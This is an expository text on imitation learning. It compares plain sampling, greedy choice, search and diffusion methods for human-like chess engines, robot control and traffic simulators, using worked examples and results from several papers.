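The version of Maia trained to imitate 1100-rated players is stronger than they are. A snapshot of its Lichess page gives it a rating of 1446 in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. A player with that rating should score about 88% against 1100-rated opponents. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing against this version to playing against a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

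Suppose 40% of players find the sound move in a difficult position, and the other 60% divide equally among six blunders. Each blunder has a probability of 10%, so the sound move is the most probable one even though most players blunder. If a game has five such positions, a player blunders three times on average and avoids all the blunders in only about one game in 98, whereas a greedy agent avoids them in every game.

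This majority vote fails when more people make the same mistake than find the sound move. Suppose that in another position 40% again find the sound move, but 45% fall into one trap and the other 15% split equally among three other mistakes. The greedy agent falls into the trap every time.

| Position | People who play the sound move | Agent at temperature 0.5 | Greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different blunders | 40% | 73% | 100% |
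| One common trap | 40% | 43% | 0% |

People do equally well in both positions, so the greedy agent's strength depends on how often they make the same mistake. Real players make some mistakes that are widely shared and others that vary from player to player. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, reports that when a player made a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicted the exact move more than 25% of the time. Such predictions would be impossible if weak play were good play with random blunders added. Maia therefore makes many recognisably human mistakes, but it leaves out those that are never the most common choice.

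Greedy choice probably also narrows the range of skill. The 1100 and 1900 versions of Maia choose the same move in 65% of positions, although a 1900-rated player should score about 99% against an 1100-rated one. Part of the difference in skill may come from how often weaker players depart from the usual move, which greedy agents always play.

### Beating the best demonstrator

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when an imitator can outperform every one of its demonstrators. They assume that the agent has learned perfectly from $k$ demonstrators, each equally likely to have supplied the action in any situation. Its policy is then the average of their policies. If $R(f_i)$ is the average reward that demonstrator $i$ earns per decision, plain sampling earns

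$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i),$$

because an average can't exceed its largest member. Plain sampling therefore cannot beat the best demonstrator.

The theorem depends on the assumption of equal shares. If two specialists each supplied records only of the positions they play well, an agent that sampled from the combined policy could play both kinds of position well and beat either specialist. The theorem also concerns the reward for single decisions, whereas a chess rating depends on whole games.

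An agent that chooses moves at a low temperature can outperform the best demonstrator because lowering the temperature moves it towards the demonstrators' majority vote. The paper proves that if an agent outperforms the best demonstrator with greedy choice, it also does so at every sufficiently low temperature. In the simplest case, a single demonstrator knows the best move but sometimes plays at random, and greedy choice removes the random moves.

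Demonstrators can also have different strengths. Suppose ten specialists each play perfectly in a different one of ten equally common kinds of position and at random in the others. With 30 legal moves and one best move, the best move has a probability of $0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13$ in every position, and each of the others has 0.03. Each specialist finds the best move 13% of the time overall, while the greedy agent always finds it.

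To test this, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained language models on transcripts of Lichess games. The models received the moves but not the board or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, one on games by players up to 1300 and one on games by players up to 1500. Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three strengths to establish its rating.

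At a temperature of 0.001, where sampling is almost greedy, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, though another passage in the paper gives about 1450 for the first model. Both exceeded their demonstrators only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its demonstrators at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games that the first model had played at temperature 0.001 and, for each of its moves, sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. A majority vote should produce this pattern, because it helps only in positions where people often make mistakes.

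The researchers attribute the third model's result to its demonstrators being too alike. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. The researchers measured the entropy of people's moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, and found that the entropy fell as the rating limit rose.

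This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Common positions come mostly from openings and endgames, and entropy is also high when players choose among several good moves, where there are no mistakes for the vote to correct. Two models with different data reached about the same level, so there may also be a limit on how well a model of this kind can play. Such a limit would explain the third result without any difference in diversity.

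### Allie's games against people

In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested their agents against people, whereas Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured strength against an engine. They trained a model called Allie on 91 million blitz games, conditioning it on both players' ratings. Allie predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win. Different versions of Allie, and Maia for comparison, played 7,483 games on Lichess against 2,412 people.

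The researchers sorted opponents into groups 200 rating points wide and estimated how strongly each agent performed against each group. The error in the table is the gap between this performance and the opponents' average rating, averaged over the groups. They used the version of Maia closest to the opponent's rating.

| Agent | Mean error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
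|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, plain sampling | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, greedy, conditioned on 2500 | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, same amount of search for every move | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, search scaled to human thinking time | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Plain sampling nearly matched the level of weak players but fell about 360 rating points short of the strongest. It scored 11.1% against people rated above 2400, and a player 360 points weaker than the opponent is expected to score about 11%.

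The greedy agent's performance rating of 1799 against weak players reflects both its decoding rule and the higher rating it imitated. The sampling agent imitated players of its opponent's rating, but the greedy agent imitated 2500-rated players whoever it faced. The result therefore doesn't measure how much stronger greedy choice alone would make an imitation of 1100-rated players. It is also a poor measure of the greedy agent's full strength, because a 700-point lead already means winning almost every game.

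The comparison is fairer against 2500-rated opponents, because both agents imitated players of about that rating. In those games, greedy choice performed 124 points better than plain sampling but 240 points below its opponents. So lowering the temperature wasn't enough to make Allie play as well as a grandmaster.

The two agents that searched tried out possible continuations before moving, using Allie's predictions of human moves and game results. One explored 50 continuations for every move. The other averaged 50 but varied the number in proportion to how long a person would probably think. Against the strongest players, varying the number raised performance from 2318 to 2528.

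Against 1100-rated players, plain sampling came closest of the five agents to the right level, but its advantage over the adaptive search was only 62 points. If the games were spread evenly over the agents and rating groups, each combination had fewer than 200 games, so this difference could be due to chance.

Search barely changed move-matching accuracy, the share of human moves that were the model's first choice. Accuracy was 55.7% for the policy without search and 55.9% with either kind of search. These figures cover players of all levels, but the adaptive search improved predictions only for players rated 2300 and above. A few better moves in critical positions can also decide a game, but accuracy weights all positions equally.

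Several players complained that Allie blundered late in the game, or thought too long when there was only one reasonable move. All the players knew they were playing a bot, so their overall impressions of how human it seemed are hard to interpret.

### Why strong players need a different method

Strong players look ahead, and a policy that chooses moves without looking ahead can't always identify which promising move works. Suppose a position has three natural-looking moves, two of which lose to a reply several moves deep. A 2500-rated player calculates and finds the right one 95% of the time. A policy that can't distinguish the three fits its training games best by giving each a probability of one third. An agent that samples from this policy picks a losing move two-thirds of the time, and a greedy agent does no better on average because its top-ranked move is right only by chance.

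The majority vote can't help here because the error comes from what the policy fails to learn, not from the demonstrators' mistakes. The same was true of the student model that couldn't identify its teacher's next useful step. Weak players calculate less, so a policy of this kind misses less when it imitates them. Plain sampling can therefore reproduce their play reasonably well, including their mistakes.

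In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report that the weakest versions of Maia outperform the players they imitate. The version trained on 1900-rated players plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in the fastest games, where people have little time to plan and rely more on intuition.

### Search with a penalty for unusual moves

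Ordinary search makes an agent stronger but can lead it to moves that people would never consider. Jacob and colleagues therefore studied searches that balance two aims: a good result and closeness to the human policy. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of move $a$ under the human policy, $Q(a)$ the result the search expects from that move, and $\pi(a)$ the probability with which the agent will play it. The agent chooses $\pi$ to maximise

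$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $p$. It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the agent pays for moving away. The solution is the human policy reweighted by the exponential of value:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b p(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}.$$

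To see why, we can use the formula for $\pi^*$ to replace $Q$, which turns the objective into $\lambda \ln Z$ minus $\lambda$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and its minimum is zero, reached when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose 60% of players make a natural-looking mistake with an expected score of 0.4, and 39.9% play a sound move with an expected score of 0.6. The remaining 0.1% find a brilliant move worth 0.7.

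| Penalty $\lambda$ | Natural mistake | Sound move | Brilliant move |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search (human policy) | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 55.1% | 44.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 16.8% | 82.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | about 0 | 1.8% | 98.2% |

A greedy agent would make the mistake every time, and lowering the temperature would make the mistake more likely. Search can correct a common mistake because it evaluates moves by their consequences instead of their popularity. With a moderate penalty, the agent usually plays the sound human move. With a very small penalty, it plays like an engine and nearly always finds a move that only one person in a thousand would play.

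The exponential formula comes from Jacob and colleagues' method for Diplomacy, a board game in which players move simultaneously. For chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time. At each position, it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)},$$

where $N$ counts all the visits to the position's moves so far and $n(a)$ those to move $a$. The first term favours moves that have led to good results, and the second favours probable human moves that the search has rarely tried. After 50 continuations, the agent plays each move with a probability proportional to its number of visits. A large $c$ keeps the agent close to the human policy.

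This search only approximates a penalised optimum, and it measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so the exponential formula describes its behaviour only roughly. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one.

They measured move-matching accuracy for three versions of Maia, each predicting players at its own level:

| Players | No search | $c = 5$ | $c = 2$ | $c = 0.5$ |
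|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100-rated | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| 1500-rated | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| 1900-rated | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

Search improved predictions most for the strongest players, and a weaker pull towards the human policy also worked best for them. Too weak a pull made predictions worse at every skill level. This explains why search harmed Maia's predictions when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested it with settings designed for a strong engine. With some further processing, search also reduced the log loss, so it improved the predicted distribution of moves as well as the top predicted move.

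The searching agents were also much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90% of games against the same model without search, while still predicting human moves better than it did. A limited search can improve both strength and resemblance to strong players because they look ahead, which the policy alone did not.

A score of 90% corresponds to a lead of about 380 rating points. That could bring the 1900 version of Maia up to the level of its players, but a similar gain would make an imitation of 1100-rated players much too strong. The agent that best predicts single moves may therefore not have the right strength, so a designer needs to check both prediction and strength. Jacob and colleagues didn't test their agents against people.

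In Diplomacy, search with the right penalty predicted people as accurately as the human policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. Search without a penalty scored well but predicted people poorly.

### Newer models and the strongest players

Better policies have since surpassed Allie's accuracy with search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which has less than a quarter of Allie's parameters and matches 57.1% of human moves without search. On the same test, Allie with search matches 55.9% and the original Maia matches 51.6%. CSSLab's *Maia-3* release lets users set both a rating and a temperature, so choosing a rating of 1100 doesn't fully determine how strong the agent will be. At a temperature of 0, the agent always plays its most probable move, as in a majority vote.

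Search still improves predictions of the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) used Stockfish to evaluate Maia-3's 16 most probable moves in each position and trained a small network to adjust their probabilities. For players rated above 3000, this reduced log loss by 21.9% overall and by 18.5% in blitz, where move-matching accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Versions trained on the same data without Stockfish's evaluations didn't show the same gains.

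The improvement was less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800 and 4.3% for those rated 2800 to 2900. This difference doesn't establish that calculation begins to matter at 2800, because below that rating Matilda had Stockfish's evaluations only for slower games, which make up about 6% of the data above 2500. The stronger evidence for calculation is that Stockfish's evaluations helped most when Maia-3's first choice lost to a tactical reply and the human player avoided that move.

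Carlson also found that between 76% and 98% of the records from players rated above 3000 came from accounts that Lichess labels as bots or has flagged for breaking its rules. An agent trained on unfiltered records at this level would mostly imitate computers.

### Mistakes under time pressure

A policy's skill can also differ from that of human players because its input doesn't include how much time they have left. Maia's developers removed moves made after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept these moves and trained two otherwise similar models, only one of which received clock information. They then sampled moves at temperature 1 in positions from human games and evaluated the moves with Stockfish.

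When human players had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The model that received the clock time as input blundered on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. When the researchers changed the first model's input to show plenty of time, its blunder rate in the same positions fell to 9.0%. The model without the clock had learned an average of relaxed and hurried play, so it was too weak when players had plenty of time and too strong when they were running out.

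Move-matching accuracy again understated the difference. Giving the model clock information raised accuracy by only 0.73 percentage points overall, and by 2.45 points when players were nearly out of time. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) found a larger overall gain of 2.38 points from adding clock information to a smaller model trained on slower games, with improvements in all eleven rating groups.

Plain sampling can therefore reproduce people's mistakes closely when the policy has the information that affects those mistakes. This is compatible with Allie's poor results against 2500-rated players. Dziwniel and Lu's figures combine players of many levels, so a shortfall among the strongest might not show up in them. The figures also come from single moves in positions that people had reached, whereas Allie had to keep playing from positions that its own moves had led to.

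## Continuous actions and long runs

A robot arm or a simulated car makes several decisions a second, each a set of real numbers. It runs in closed loop, meaning it has to continue from wherever its earlier actions have taken it. Over a long run, even a small error in the policy's probabilities can therefore spoil most of a sampling agent's behaviour.

### A 1% error over 500 steps

Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability at each step to actions that no demonstrator would take. Over 500 steps, an agent that samples from it takes at least one such action with probability $1-0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%, and takes five on average. Each can lead to a situation absent from the records, such as a gripper that has closed just beside the kettle's handle. The policy has no examples of what people do there, so its next action is more likely to be bad too. Zhou, Hu and colleagues show a simulated car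 that drifts slightly further at each step until it leaves the road.

Traffic simulation gives a model many chances to make an error. If a model picks a new motion every half second for each of 128 road users, it makes 2,048 draws in eight seconds. At an error rate of 0.1% per draw, 87% of such scenes would contain at least one bad motion.

Truncation helps on a single step only if it removes fewer human actions than bad ones, and the same is true of whole runs. Suppose that sharpening the probabilities removes every bad action, but also removes an unusual route that 10% of people take at one point in the task. The sharpened agent is then at a total variation distance of 0.10 from people. If the policy's error is 0.1% per step, plain sampling goes wrong in 39% of 500-step runs, so sharpening is better. If the error is 0.01% per step, plain sampling goes wrong in only 5% of runs, so it is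 better than sharpening. The two methods do equally well at an error of about 0.02% per step.

The loss of variety also accumulates. If 10% of people do something unusual at each of twenty points, only 12% do the usual thing at all twenty. The sharpened agent always does the usual thing, so its distance from people is 0.88. Plain sampling is much closer, even if it goes wrong in 39% of runs. A long run is therefore not enough to justify sharpening. The choice depends on how the policy's errors compare with the number of points at which people differ.

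### How errors grow with length

An older analysis assumes that an imitator never recovers from its first mistake. If it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a mistake at step $t$ spoils all the remaining steps, the expected number of spoiled steps in a run of length $H$ is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1) \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and 500 steps, the loss is about 12 steps, compared with 0.05 for an agent that recovers at once. Doubling the length of the run quadruples the loss.

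Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is too pessimistic for policies trained on log loss. They measure how far apart two distributions over whole runs are by the squared Hellinger distance, $D^2=\int(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$. Suppose that training picks the policy with the lowest log loss from a finite set $\Pi$ that includes the demonstrators' own policy. With $n$ recorded runs, and with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

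$$D^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\gamma)}{n}.$$

The bound does not depend on the length of the runs. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded runs and 95% confidence, the total variation distance is below 0.06 whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000.

Long runs make small errors easier to detect. A policy that wastes 1% of its probability at every step gives each recorded 500-step run only about one 150th of the probability it would otherwise have. After a few recorded runs, the log loss will favour a candidate without this fault. Foster and colleagues' guarantee about the reward an imitator earns is weaker when its demonstrators act partly at random, as people do. But the bound on the distribution of runs still holds, and a representative agent needs only that bound.

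The weak point is the assumption that the set includes the demonstrators' own policy, which is unlikely to be exactly true for a network trained on people. Performance did not get worse with length in the researchers' control experiments, which used a walking simulation and an Atari game, but the demonstrators were trained agents rather than people. The language models Cao and colleagues tested were also trained with log loss, and their samples did get worse with length.

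Continuous actions add a further problem, because an imitator can't reproduce a real number exactly. If it is driving a car, for example, its steering angle will always be off by a fraction of a degree. This is harmless if deviations fade. If each step adds 0.1 millimetres of error and shrinks the existing error by 2%, the total never exceeds 5 millimetres. But if each step enlarges the existing error by 2%, a single error of 0.1 millimetres grows to 2 metres in 500 steps.

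Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially even when the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and the machine is stable, meaning that disturbances fade by themselves. They construct pairs of machines, each with its own demonstrator, that the imitator can't distinguish using the records. A smooth, deterministic imitator that matches the records closely has to act in a way that destabilises one of the two machines. Adding the same amount of random noise in every situation doesn't help.

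An agent can avoid this result by using randomness that depends on the situation, by choosing several actions at once, or by learning from records that spread widely enough around the usual path. In a simulation of the hard case, a policy trained to predict the average action built up large errors. A diffusion policy, which samples its actions by a method described below, did better, and improved further when it carried out four or eight actions at a time. The case is artificial, though, since taking no action eventually beat every learned policy.

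Choosing several actions at once also helped in traffic simulation. Zhou, Hu and colleagues trained models to predict the next 0.1, 0.5 or 1 second of movement, and these scored 0.678, 0.727 and 0.734 for realism in the Waymo contest. Longer predictions also meant fewer random draws, so the researchers varied prediction length and draw frequency separately. A one-second model scored 0.741 with one draw a second, 0.747 with two and 0.734 with five. Frequent draws give errors more chances to enter, but a car is slow to react to others if draws are too rare.

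### When the average is an action nobody takes

Many policies for continuous control output one action and train on the squared difference between it and the recorded action. For a recorded action $a$ and a prediction $\hat a$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\hat a)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \big(\mathbb{E}[a]-\hat a\big)^2,$$

which is smallest when the prediction is the average action. Suppose half of drivers pass a fallen branch 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 1.5 metres to the right. The average action is to drive straight over the branch. This is neither typical nor the most probable action, since no driver does it.

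Sampling from a bell curve fitted to the same drivers doesn't solve the problem. The curve peaks at the branch and has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. If a car has to stay at least a metre from the centre to miss the branch, about half the samples hit it. Another common design divides each control into bins and predicts the controls separately, which avoids averaging but loses the coordination between them. If people turn a robot's wrist and elbow both clockwise or both anticlockwise, equally often, separate draws get the combination wrong half the time. Pearce and colleagues show both faults in a simulated claw machine, where the agent sometimes reaches for points that no demonstrator chose.

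They propose diffusion models instead. Training mixes a recorded action $a$ with Gaussian noise $z$ at a randomly chosen noise level $\tau$,

$$a_\tau = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\,a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\,z,$$

where $\bar\alpha_\tau$ sets the proportions. From the mixture, the noise level and the situation, a network learns to predict the noise. To act, the agent starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of, say, 50 steps. The network also trains on squared error, so at high noise its prediction averages over people's different options. But the random start favours one option slightly, and the later steps settle on it. Different starts lead some runs to the left of the branch and others to the right.

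Averaging may matter less in robotics than this argument suggests. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) found few situations with several distinct recorded actions in standard robot simulation benchmarks, and policies that predict a single action remained competitive there. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) likewise describes the idea that robot data contains such alternatives as a conjecture of earlier work. Diffusion policies could still be better because, as Simchowitz and colleagues argue, the kind of randomness these policies use can limit the growth of errors even when the demonstrator has only one way of doing the task.

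### Three ways to sample in a simulated kitchen

Pearce and colleagues tested diffusion policies on the 566 kitchen demonstrations, in which people moved a robot arm through virtual reality. Each demonstration followed one of 25 sequences of four tasks, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle. The researchers used the same trained models with three sampling methods:

- Plain sampling removes the noise in 50 steps and uses the result.
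- Diffusion-X then repeats the last denoising step several more times, which moves the action towards a more probable one nearby.
- Diffusion-KDE draws many actions, estimates how densely the others surround each one, and uses the one in the most crowded region.

Diffusion-KDE is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, with closeness as the measure of similarity. If 60% of people reach for the kettle and 40% for the microwave with equal precision, Diffusion-KDE should reach for the kettle almost every time. Diffusion-X should roughly preserve the 60–40 split, because its extra steps begin after the action has settled near one option.

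In the table, completion is the share of runs with at least four completed tasks, which is 98% for people. The other columns give Wasserstein distances from the demonstrations, so lower is better.

| Network and method | Completion | States visited | Timing | Task order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, average action | 0.50 | 0.443 | 6.40 | 1.91 |
| Mid-sized, plain sampling | 0.68 | 0.373 | 6.06 | 1.31 |
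| Mid-sized, Diffusion-X | 0.77 | 0.344 | 5.24 | 1.06 |
| Mid-sized, Diffusion-KDE | 0.79 | 0.439 | 6.77 | 1.60 |
| Transformer, average action | 0.69 | 0.397 | 5.85 | 1.47 |
| Transformer, plain sampling | 0.77 | 0.340 | 4.11 | 1.35 |
| Transformer, Diffusion-X | 0.88 | 0.365 | 4.65 | 1.17 |
| Transformer, Diffusion-KDE | 0.89 | 0.418 | 5.28 | 1.31 |

With the mid-sized network, Diffusion-X completed more runs than plain sampling and behaved more like people. These two improvements are partly linked, because people almost never fail, and an agent that fails in a third of its runs does not resemble them. Diffusion-KDE completed slightly more runs than Diffusion-X but was further from people than plain sampling on the other three measures, so selecting on completion alone would have picked the least representative of the three methods.

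With the transformer, the most capable of the three networks tested, plain sampling was closest to people on states and timing. Diffusion-X reduced the distance from people on states by 0.039 with the simplest network and by 0.029 with the mid-sized one, but increased it by 0.025 with the transformer. Timing followed the same pattern. We would expect this if better models have fewer bad actions for sharpening to remove.

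However, the evidence is limited, because each figure averages three training runs and the transformer's differences are only about two standard errors for states and one for timing. Diffusion-X kept a small lead on task order and a larger one on completion. The better network was also slower, making about four decisions a second under plain sampling, compared with sixteen for the mid-sized one.

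The Counter-Strike results don't show the same pattern. The agents learned from 45,000 recorded moments of one skilled player, who defended a platform against approaching enemies. With a small image-processing network, Diffusion-X raised the game score from 12.9 to 17.3. With a larger network, it raised the score from 19.0 to 24.0, and the distance from the player's two-second action sequences fell from 50.4 to 44.4. The better network gained at least as much from sharpening. But the player scored 36.5, and a sample of the player's own sequences had a distance of only 0.38, so even the better network probably still made many errors that sharpening could remove. The researchers left out Diffusion-KDE because it was slower.

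### How many motions to keep in traffic

Most of the leading traffic simulators since 2024 generate movement the way language models generate text, by choosing from a fixed vocabulary. SMART, a widely used open model, has a vocabulary of 2,048 half-second motions and draws one for each road user at each step. In practice, developers restrict the draw to the $K$ most probable motions. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) found that $K$ had to be fairly large for a good realism score. The team used 40 in most tests and 48 in their contest entry, at temperature 1.

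*Learning Rollout from Sampling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared different numbers of motions on Waymo's full validation set. The realism score was 0.7545 with 5 motions, 0.7654 with 32 and 0.7629 with 64. The best number for the score may be smaller than the best number for resemblance in general, because the score gives extra weight to collisions and to leaving the road.

The best size also differed between scenes. The researchers compared the 2% of scenes in which the original model scored highest (easy) with the 2% in which it scored lowest (hard). In the easy scenes, realism fell slightly as the set grew, from 0.9039 with 5 motions to 0.9018 with 32 and 0.9005 with 64. In the hard scenes, realism improved with larger sets. The model's probabilities had higher entropy in these scenes, so a small set removed more real possibilities. But because the hard scenes were chosen by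 low scores, they may include both scenes in which people's behaviour really varies and scenes that the model had learned poorly.

Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore let the size depend on the entropy $H_t$ at each step:

$$K_t = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max}-k_{\min}}{1+e^{-H_t}}, \qquad k_{\min}=16,\; k_{\max}=80.$$

This scored 0.7670 on the full set and 0.9038 in the easy scenes, where it almost matched keeping 5 motions. The formula doesn't explain the easy-scene score. Entropy is never negative, so the fraction is always at least half its maximum and $K_t$ never falls below 48. According to the researchers, a set that large should do worse in easy scenes than a set of 5 or 32.

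### Training on the simulator's own runs

Developers can train the simulator in the situations that its own errors create, instead of removing motions when it runs. However, it is hard to know what a person would have done in those situations. Suppose a recorded driver turned left, but the simulated car goes straight on. Training the car to return to the recorded path would teach it to swerve across the junction.

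The method that Zhang, Karkus and colleagues propose, CAT-K, keeps the simulated car near the recording. At each step, it does the following:

1. Find the model's $K$ most probable motions.
2. Carry out the one that brings the car closest to its next recorded position.
3. Train the model to prefer whichever of all 2,048 motions would best return the car to the recording from where it now is.

With $K=1$ the car always makes the model's most probable motion, and with $K=2{,}048$ it follows the recording as closely as the vocabulary allows. The researchers used $K=32$, which raised realism from 0.7581 to 0.7616 in their tests on a sample of scenes. Training on runs of the most probable motions lowered realism to 0.6361, and training on runs sampled from the top five lowered it to 0.6478.

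CAT-K doesn't seem to have reduced variety. A common check is to simulate the same scene 32 times and measure the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the simulated ones. This distance is small only if the simulations are accurate and varied enough for one of them to match what happened. CAT-K barely changed it, from 1.32 metres to 1.31, whereas training on the most probable motions increased it to 1.87.

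CAT-K gave a small gain without a larger model. On the contest's test scenes, the model scored 0.7702 with CAT-K, compared with 0.7671 after careful tuning without it. A model with 14 times as many parameters scored 0.7614.

A second experiment shows how averaging can return during fine-tuning. The researchers trained a policy that drove one car and always took its most probable action. Fine-tuning the policy on its own most probable runs reduced its average distance from the recorded path from 1.36 to 1.18 metres, but the car left the road more often, in 1.38% of cases, up from 0.53%. The fine-tuning had pulled all of the policy's options towards one recorded path, including options that suited a different manoeuvre. With CAT-K, the car left the road in 0.35% of cases.

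### Rewarding realism

Reinforcement learning, which makes actions more probable when they lead to a high reward, can reduce variety even when the reward is for resembling people. Wang, Chen and colleagues give a reward at each step of

$$\pm\, e^{-\alpha d},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the recorded position, $\alpha$ is a constant, and the sign is negative if the car collides. Each scene has only one recording, but similar scenes have different ones. Averaged over these, the reward is highest where the most human paths lie close together. An agent that only maximised it would always head for that place, much as Diffusion-KDE does.

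A penalty for moving away from the original policy limits this effect, but the training still substantially lowered the entropy of the model's motion choices in both easy and hard scenes. The researchers interpret this as a reduction in uncertainty, which may be right, since SMART's realism rose from 0.7591 to 0.7675. However, realism hardly changed for a model that had already trained with CAT-K, going from 0.7687 to 0.7688. The researchers also didn't compare the new entropy with that of human drivers.

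Rewarding the Waymo score itself should be safer, because that score partly rewards variety. *RLFTSim* (2026) reports that one pass of this training improved every part of SMART's score, and that the result beat CAT-K. Rewards based on the original imitation objective were not effective at making the traffic more realistic.

The effect of further training depends on the algorithm and the strength of its penalty. Pei and colleagues started from a model trained with CAT-K, which had a realism of 0.7734. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms lowered this to between 0.7611 and 0.7701, and the distance to the closest simulated path grew from 1.40 metres to between 1.46 and 1.55. Their own algorithm rewards futures that score above 0.77, roughly the model's average, and penalises those below. It raised realism to 0.7740, with a distance of 1.42 metres. A penalty ten times weaker gave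 lower realism and a larger distance.

A second round of CAT-K training raised realism to 0.7746, while the distance stayed at 1.42. Two rounds of CAT-K without reinforcement learning gave the same distance, so the earlier small increase in distance isn't clear evidence that the reward reduced variety. In the contest, the finished model had the smallest distance of the leading entries the researchers list, at 1.29 metres.

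A reward for good driving can have a much larger effect. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) left the simulator unchanged and trained a second model to rate each candidate motion from 0 to 1 for safety and obedience to traffic rules. They multiply each candidate's probability by $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the rating and $\beta$ sets its influence, and then sample a motion using the reweighted probabilities. Penalised search in chess reweights human moves in the same way. The table shows the share of scenes with at least one collision or traffic violation, and how far simulated paths are from recorded ones.

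| | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with a violation | Average distance | Distance of the closest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 5.2% | 20.7% | – | – |
| Simulator with top-$K$ sampling | 15.7% | 36.5% | 3.88 m | 1.99 m |
| Simulator with reweighting | 10.8% | 26.6% | 3.55 m | 3.34 m |

The original simulator produced scenes with collisions three times as often as recorded traffic, and abnormal behaviour became more common as each run went on. Reweighting brought both rates closer to those of real traffic. But the realism score fell from 0.7647 to 0.7189, and the simulated path closest to the recording was hardly closer than the average path. This suggests repeated simulations of a scene had become nearly identical.

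Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that the lower score partly reflects a fault in the recordings. A driver may brake for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors couldn't detect, so a simulator that copies the data learns to stop for no visible reason. Avoiding such stops could lower the score without making the traffic less human. But the fault doesn't explain why the simulated paths became so alike. The distributions of speed and turning speed, pooled over all scenes, moved closer to those of real traffic, so a designer who checked only these and the accident rates would have missed the loss of variety.

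## Conditioning on the demonstrator, the outcome or the goal

Simulated runs can vary as much as people's do and still resemble nobody's, because a single run may mix the habits of several people. Suppose half the demonstrators always turn left and the other half always turn right. A policy that sees only the current junction learns to turn left with probability 0.5. Over ten junctions, an agent that samples from this policy is equally likely to take any of 1,024 routes, but the demonstrators take only two of them (all left and all right). More data wouldn't help, because the policy's probabilities are already correct at each junction.

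Drawing an identity at the start of each run and keeping it fixed solves the problem. The policy conditions on either "left-turner" or "right-turner", so each run goes the same way throughout, half of them left and half right.

A policy that remembers its whole run doesn't need a label, because it can infer whom it is imitating from its own earlier actions. In the office where half the workers pause in 2% of minutes and half in 18%, ten minutes without a pause raise the probability that the worker belongs to the first group from 50% to 86%, so the policy lowers the chance of a pause from 10% to 4.3%. Sampling this way gives exactly the same distribution of hours as drawing a group first. But many policies have short memories. Pearce and colleagues gave their kitchen agents only the two latest observations, so the state of the kitchen was an agent's only clue to whose sequence of tasks it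 was following.

An agent conditioned on a demonstrator's identity still needs to sample its actions. Workers in both groups sometimes pause, but a greedy agent given either group's label never does. Labels also omit some differences between demonstrators. Allie and Maia-3 take a chess rating as input, but players with the same rating differ in other ways, such as how readily they attack, and the policy has to infer these differences from the moves so far.

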